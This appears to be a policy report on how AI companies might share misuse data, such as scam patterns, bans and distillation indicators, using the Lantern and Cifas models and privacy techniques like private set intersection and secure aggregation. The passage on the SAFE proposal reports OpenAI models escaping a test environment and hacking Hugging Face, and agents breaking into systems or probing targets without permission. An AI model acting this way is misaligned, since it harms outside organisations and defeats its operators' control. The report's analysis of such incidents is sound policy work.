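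Lantern publishes its totals without naming the companies behind them, but its 2025 report divides signals by type of platform and attributes three sextortion signals to an email provider. Few email providers take part, so a reader might guess which one it was. Three signals are too few to matter much, but a separate row for AI companies would reveal OpenAI's figures if OpenAI were the only AI specialist contributing. Merging that row with another would prevent this.

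Lantern also lets companies send a signal to only selected participants. It gives financial firms a separate database that they can read but not add to, and technology companies put information there only when a case involves money. An AI company could use the same arrangement to give a bank a scammer's payment details without sharing them with other labs.

Lantern's participants already share one kind of information that closely resembles an AI misuse technique. They contributed 32,729 keywords and AI prompts in 2025, up from 367 the year before. A prompt used to make abusive images can help every image-generator company test its filters, much as shared jailbreaks do.

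Reciprocity, the rule that members must file cases as well as use them, is the hardest feature of Cifas for AI companies to copy. Cifas can require it because each member loses money to fraud and wants the others' records. AI companies lose little to romance scams, but they might accept a duty to contribute if the scheme also covered distillation and stolen API keys, which cost them money directly.

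### When the list is wrong

A Cifas case can affect someone's applications for bank accounts, phones and loans for up to six years. Wikipedia quotes Cifas welcoming automated decisions, which let members decline high-risk applicants immediately, without staff investigating the warning. A mistake by one bank can therefore lead several others to refuse the same person within days.

*The Fraud Justice Systems*, an older study of how British institutions deal with fraud, treated these records as a punishment. It counted 135,485 of them, 13 per cent of all the sanctions it found. Criminal sanctions made up 17 per cent, nearly all for unpaid television licences. A bank can therefore impose something close to a penalty without a judge hearing the customer's side.

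People can challenge a record. Cifas' *Information for consumers* advises them to ask the organisation that refused them for an explanation, including which fraud-prevention services it used. They can complain to the member that filed the case, then to Cifas, and in many cases to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free public body that settles disputes with financial firms. But many people discover the record only after an organisation has refused them, and they may need a bank account while they dispute it.

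There seems to be no published error rate for the database. If 90,000 of the cases from the first half of 2026 were accusations against the person named, and 1 per cent of those were wrong (an invented rate), 900 people would have had a false record. Nobody outside Cifas can tell whether the real number is closer to 90 or 9,000.

Lantern is more careful, because someone has to review a signal before uploading it, and a company that receives one has to find a violation of its own rules before it acts. In a small experiment, one platform sent another the usernames that offenders had given out for further contact, and the recipient found grounds to act against 73.5 per cent of them. If it had skipped its own check and banned everyone on the list, more than a quarter of the bans would have had no evidence from its own service behind them. Some of those people may well have been guilty, but others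 may have had a similar username.

Before Lantern launched, the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) assessed the program. Its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* warned that companies might act on signals automatically because they feared legal consequences for ignoring one. It also found that some legal teams advised against joining because sharing users' personal data might conflict with their companies' privacy policies, even though fighting child abuse is an uncontroversial goal. AI companies would face the same objection if they shared real users' names, and it would be unrelated to competition.

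Careless sharing would also make it harder for wrongly banned users to clear their names. If Anthropic had sent every ban to the Forum's other five members and they had all copied it, each of the 1,700 users whose bans Anthropic reversed in the second half of 2025 would have needed to win up to six appeals. AI companies have no ombudsman to settle disputes with their users. In Lantern, only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it, so other companies could ignore a mistaken signal but not delete it.

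Losing access to one chatbot is usually a nuisance, but a translator or programmer shut out of all the leading ones at once could lose work, and a small firm that built its product on these models might have to close. A wrong listing will do more harm as people rely on AI more.

Sharing also has benefits. In another Lantern case, signals from Twitch led Meta to a man who appeared to be abusing several boys. He turned out to coach at a children's football academy in Britain, and police arrested him. Most people would accept some unjustified reviews for a result like that, provided the users reviewed suffer nothing worse. A romance scam can also ruin its victims, so a warning that leads B to examine forty suspicious accounts is easy to justify.

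Automatic bans are much harder to justify, even when the accounts are obviously fake. The fraud group may have paid with stolen cards, and if B blocks every card on A's list, it blocks their real owners. AI companies could copy Cifas and label those details as belonging to victims. For a genuine customer who broke the rules, they would need the rest of the British system too: a common standard of proof, an expiry date for the record, and someone independent to hear complaints. That would be expensive to build for the few cases in which a rival needs the customer's name as well as a description of what they did.

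## Can misuse patterns be shared without exposing customers?

A company can often warn a rival about a fraud group without identifying anyone, because the rival rarely needs a customer's name to stop the group. If the warning depends on account details or numbers, the company can hide most of them. The methods range from leaving the numbers out to computing on data that nobody can read, and each can fail.

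### Describing a technique without numbers

Suppose AI company A tells AI company B that scammers are running companion apps in which an invented person chats for two weeks and then mentions an uncle who got rich from cryptocurrency. A suggests looking for apps in which hundreds of conversations reach the uncle story on about the same day. B can search its own records for this pattern. A's message contains no account details or usage counts, so B can't use it to estimate A's size or find A's customers. A tool such as Anthropic's Clio, which groups similar conversations, could produce a first draft of such a message for an investigator to check.

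This fails when a detail is too distinctive. If the fraud went through the Portuguese insurer's assistant and A mentions "an insurer in Portugal", B can identify the customer from the insurer's own press release. A could write "a financial firm" instead, but if it keeps removing details it is left with "fraudsters abuse customer-service assistants", which gives B nothing to search for. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information without context or clear relevance becomes noise for recipients. Someone at A therefore has to judge how much detail each note needs, without knowing everything B could combine it with.

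### Old figures and pooled totals

Some questions can only be answered with numbers, such as whether fraud through resellers is growing across the industry. If A waits a year to release its figures, they will be less useful to B's salespeople, since the insurer may have changed supplier by then. But the fraud group will also have changed what it does, so delayed figures are useful for studying trends but not for warnings.

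Companies can also send their counts to a trusted intermediary, which publishes only the total. With only two contributors, each can work out the other's count by subtracting its own from the total. If A and B together banned 550 accounts for fraud and A banned 300, A can tell that B banned 250.

When three companies contribute to a total, each learns less about the others than when only two do. If A, B and C report 900 bans in total, A can subtract its own 300 and find that B and C made 600 between them, but not how many each made. If A and B share their figures, however, they can work out that C made 350. In a group of any size, all the members but one can work out the last one's figure by cooperating. The antitrust authorities' safety zone, since withdrawn, required at least five contributors, which makes such cooperation harder to arrange.

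Combined totals can also reveal a new member's figure. If five companies report a total of 1,000 bans in one quarter and six report 1,400 in the next, the newcomer probably banned about 400. The intermediary could prevent this by adding new companies to the total several at a time. But it would still see every company's figure, and a hacker, a careless employee or a court order could expose all of those figures.

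### Matching accounts

To use A's indicators, B needs to know whether any of its users are on A's list of banned accounts. A could send hashes instead of phone numbers, and B would compare them with hashes of its own users' numbers.

A good hash function can't be reversed, but B can hash every possible phone number and compare the results with A's list. There are ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so at a billion guesses a second, B can recover the whole list in ten seconds. Payment cards have 16 digits, but the first eight usually identify the issuer and the last is a check digit. That leaves seven unknown digits for any one issuer, and B can try all ten million combinations in a hundredth of a second.

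A deliberately slow hash function helps a little. If each guess takes a tenth of a second, B needs about 32 years to try every phone number on one processor, but only 12 days on a thousand. Mixing a secret key into the hash stops outsiders from guessing, but not B, because A and B must both have the key to compare their lists.

Private set intersection solves the guessing problem by giving each company a secret that it never shares. In a toy version with tiny numbers, A's secret is 3 and B's is 7:

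1. Both companies use the same public rule to turn each phone number into an ordinary number. One fraudster's phone number becomes 5.
2. Each company raises 5 to the power of its own secret, divides by 23 and keeps only the remainder. A gets 10 and B gets 17.
3. They swap results and repeat the step on what they have received. B turns the 10 into 14, and A turns the 17 into 14.

The two secrets can be applied in either order, so a phone number on both lists always produces the same final result, and one that starts as 6 would end as 4. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out the secrets from them, and B can't test its guesses alone because it doesn't know A's secret. Each company learns only which entries match and how long the other's list is, and both can disguise the length of their lists with dummy entries. Since 2019, Google has used a related technique to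 tell people whether their passwords appear in stolen collections without learning the passwords.

Matching customer identifiers across providers could help against distillation. According to an advisory on Chinese distillation by the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), distillers deliberately spread their work over several providers, buy premium subscriptions in bulk, and use software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. If they use the same payment card at two providers, private set intersection will find it without revealing the cards that don't match. But the agencies also describe resellers that automatically obscure who is sending a request. The two providers may then have no identifier in common, and even a one-digit difference prevents a match.

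The method also depends on members entering only accounts they have banned. B could instead enter the email addresses of purchasing managers at 500 insurers. If A had carelessly entered all its customers, B would learn from the matches which of those insurers buy from A. Members therefore need a limit on list length or an outside check on where the entries come from.

A variation reveals only how many entries match. Two companies could use that number to estimate how many fraud groups both have missed.

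### Adding up figures that nobody sees

Secure multi-party computation removes the need for an intermediary that sees everyone's figures. Each company splits its figure into random pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the other members. In this invented example, company A banned 300 accounts, B banned 250 and C banned 350, and all sums keep only their last three digits.

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
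|---|---|---|---|
| A's 300 | 512 | 641 | 147 |
| B's 250 | 803 | 119 | 328 |
| C's 350 | 76 | 930 | 344 |
| Sum of the pieces received | 391 | 690 | 819 |

Three companies can find the total of their figures without revealing them if each splits its figure into pieces and shares them with the others. Company A's pieces add up to 1,300, which becomes 300 because only the last three digits count. Company B sees only one of those pieces, 641, which could belong to any figure. Each company then announces the sum of the pieces it received, and the three sums add up to 1,900, which becomes 900, the correct total.

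But A can still subtract its own 300 from the total. As *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* describes it, multi-party computation guarantees that participants learn nothing about each other's inputs except what they can infer from the result. It hides the figures from whoever adds them up, but it doesn't prevent the total from revealing too much.

MIT's SCRAM platform applied a similar idea to companies' losses from cyberattacks. It used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) calls SCRAM a relatively simple prototype. People had to enter the data by hand on machines with no network connection, a central body managed the keys and combined the data, and the system could only count and add. One firm formatted its data wrongly, which damaged the analysis. Still, the pilot showed that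 companies can compute simple, useful statistics about cyberattacks this way, and misuse totals also need only counting and adding.

The idea is older in finance. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011) set out a "secure sum" that lets financial firms calculate their combined risk without disclosing their own. *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026) adds fraud detection as a possible use and describes protocols that remain secure even if some participants conspire. Even then, the conspirators can subtract their own figures from the total to learn the combined figure for the other firms.

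### Adding random errors

Companies can make subtraction less informative by adding a random number to the total before publishing it. Differential privacy is the standard way to decide how large that number should be. It limits how much including any one item can change the probability of each possible result. If the limit is a factor of 1.65, the usual method adds an error whose average size is twice the largest change one item could make to the total.

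Adding random noise to a published total of banned accounts can hide a single account without distorting the total much. One account changes the total by one, so an average error of 2 is enough to hide it, and 900 might become 898. But hiding a company that could contribute up to 350 accounts takes an average error of 700, which makes the total useless.

The Portuguese insurer is a harder case, because A could hide its 12,000 flagged requests only by publishing a count that is off by 24,000 on average. A could count customers instead of requests, so that the insurer changes the figure by only one. B might then see 0 or 3 insurers in Portugal when the true number is 1, so it couldn't tell whether A had any. But the same error would keep anyone outside A from learning much about misuse in Portuguese insurance.

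If a company publishes the same figure 100 times with fresh noise, a reader can average the results and reduce the error to about a tenth. This weakens the privacy protection, so the company has to limit how often it publishes. Noise also hides small numbers, such as the first four cases of a new scam. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, where most totals are large enough to remain useful after noise is added.

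### Which methods fit which information

| Kind of misuse information | Most suitable method | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Private set intersection, for banned accounts only | Fraudsters with new details don't match |
| Techniques | A written description without counts | Deciding how much detail to leave out |
| Case accounts | A written account without the names of customers and victims | Readers may recognise an unusual customer |
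| Rates and counts | Pooled totals from multi-party computation, published late | Members can subtract when there are few of them |
| Breakdowns by customer type | Broad categories, counts of customers instead of requests, added noise | Enough noise to hide a customer also hides the pattern |

Breakdowns by customer type are the hardest to share, because only a few companies sell the most capable models and no mathematical method can add more contributors. The Forum's six members could probably publish a useful combined figure for "financial services, Europe", but not for insurers in Portugal. Case accounts that involve a genuine business customer are also hard to share, because encryption can't make a story less recognisable. Descriptions of misuse techniques are easier to share because they only need to be written carefully.

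### Who could run the exchange

A group that shares misuse patterns needs someone to admit members, agree on formats and run the software. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly, so a government or private intermediary has to arrange the sharing. This overstates the risk of sharing jailbreaks and scam scripts, but it is reasonable for customer figures.

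For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what would most improve AI security. Dedicated systems for sharing threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. There are five main candidates to run such a system for sharing information about misuse.

| Possible host | Who takes part | What it covers | What exists |
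|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large US developers | Attacks on models and dangerous capabilities | A working exchange since 2025 |
| AI-ISAC | Not settled | Threats to AI security | A proposal, with no announced opening |
| Government centre (Gold Eagle) | US agencies and industry | Software flaws found with AI | A system that receives reports |
| Private standards body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety standards | A plan to launch by early 2027 |
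| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | A coalition of more than 120 organisations | Unauthorised actions by AI agents | A draft for public comment |

None of them was designed with romance scams in mind.

The Forum has the advantage of already operating. Its members have signed rules on how they may use shared information, and it wants to host safety tools for companies outside its membership. These tools could include software for matching banned accounts. But with only six members, a pooled total would do little to hide each company's figures.

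The Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) in July 2025. The plan assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, a center for AI standards in the Commerce Department, and the White House's cyber office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA had already published a playbook in January 2025 with voluntary procedures for sharing information about threats to AI systems (CISA, 2025). In February 2026, a senior CISA official described the AI-ISAC as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). There is no public sign that it has opened since.

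An AI-ISAC could include banks, hospitals and small developers as well as the big labs, which would add contributors to the pooled totals. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want one because developers and national security agencies each know things about attackers that the other needs. They are concerned that a foreign state could secretly tamper with a model, which is a very different problem from fraud.

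IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) rather than creating a new body. IT-ISAC, the IT industry's centre, would gain from that choice, but a new body does take years to earn its members' trust. The same reasoning applies to scams, for which the Global Signal Exchange already has members and software.

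A government centre would not compete for customers, so A could safely give it the Portuguese row. The closest thing now operating is Gold Eagle, which the Treasury manages. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* explains that Gold Eagle collects reports of software vulnerabilities found with AI and decides which to fix first. A company can learn of a flaw there and repair its software, but it won't learn who is misusing a rival's model.

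Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre to combine what the government and companies know. Hersman says that channels built for cyberattacks won't suit biological threats, where the relevant intelligence is highly classified. On 12 June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over a weakness that the company considered narrow. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman attributes the confusion partly to the lack of any routine way to share facts.

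The episode is also an argument against a government centre, because a company may hesitate to report a jailbreak to a government that could shut down its product in response. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, adds that AI companies might withhold information from a government safety institute that shares it too widely. The institute also might not know what to ask for.

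The government's own plans also look unsettled. Geller (2026) reported in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that CISA, which runs the existing service for sharing information about cyber threats, was missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

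Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that would operate without government oversight, and they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Nothing public suggests that it will handle misuse data, but it could help by defining what counts as a fraud ban, since a total means little if each company counts differently. However, three competitors would be a very poor group for pooling figures, and smaller developers might distrust definitions written by the largest ones.

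Ball proposes a different kind of private body, which the government would authorise and AI companies could choose to join. Members would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball doesn't make sharing misuse information a condition of that protection, but Congress could. Ball wants several such bodies to compete, in which case they would have to exchange warnings or each would have only part of the information.

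The newest candidate is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists its drafters as contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. They modelled it on NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots. OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

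SAFE would mostly collect reports of what AI agents do on their own. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report an agent that breaks into another organisation's system, exposes confidential data, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. Members would send a confidential report within four business days, preserve the evidence and, where appropriate, publish a preliminary account within 30 days. These categories would not cover a criminal who uses a model to write scam messages.

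SAFE's strength is its breadth, since the alliance includes security firms and infrastructure companies that the Forum leaves out. It also plans to turn reports into reusable tests and detection rules, so that a small developer could benefit without seeing anyone's customer data. But Cybersecurity Dive points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the alliance, and Cawley (2026) reported in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that Google was also absent at its launch. Those three companies hold many of the records that matter most for misuse. In early September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments.

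Aviation reporting also has protections that SAFE lacks. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, recalls reporting his own accidental entry into restricted airspace. He trusted NASA's reporting system because the agency has no power to punish pilots and no commercial interest in the outcome, and because reporting promptly gave him limited immunity. SAFE has no comparable public body at its centre. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers", and members that report have no formal legal protection. Accascina suggests keeping reports confidential and publishing the lessons by default, which would suit misuse techniques equally well.

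### Problems that the methods don't solve

Encryption can remove a company's reason for refusing to share, but the company still needs an incentive to contribute. Private set intersection provides some, because a company that enters an empty list gets no matches. Pooled totals provide none, because A can enter zero and still learn from the total of 600 exactly how many accounts B and C banned together. Nobody would notice, because the method hides individual entries. The Cyber Threat Alliance's rule that every member must contribute would therefore be easier to enforce for written warnings than for encrypted counts.

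Another difficulty, raised by a reader of Accascina's article, is that outsiders can't see misuse that an AI company doesn't disclose, whereas air traffic controllers can see a plane even if its pilot reports nothing. An exchange for AI companies would have to rely on their word, or on auditors who can inspect their records.

Smaller companies may lack the engineers to run these systems and the investigators to write useful warnings, but they still need the warnings because abusers look for the weakest safeguards. The US agencies' advisory lists Grok, whose developer is outside the Forum, among the models that Chinese companies distilled. If a host published descriptions of techniques openly, small companies could use them without joining anything, but so could fraudsters. That risk is probably worth taking for a romance-scam script, because the fraudsters already know their own script, but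 publishing a working jailbreak could teach it to abusers who don't know it.

Secret inputs also make mistakes harder to find. If C accidentally enters two quarters of bans instead of one, 700 rather than 350, the total rises from 900 to 1,250, and the members may conclude that fraud has grown by 39 per cent. Software can reject an impossible entry, such as 350,000, but 700 looks plausible. A company could also lie, perhaps to make its own share of the problem look small. Auditors could check a sample of entries against the company's records, but the company would have to show them those records.

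Matching can make a false accusation look more convincing. Suppose companies A and B have ten million users in common and each wrongly flags one in a thousand of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about ten innocent people will appear on both lists. But if the companies use similar classifiers, they may make the same mistakes, and as many as 10,000 could appear on both. An investigator at B might treat a match with A as independent confirmation, even though both companies' classifiers had misread the same job seeker's résumé.
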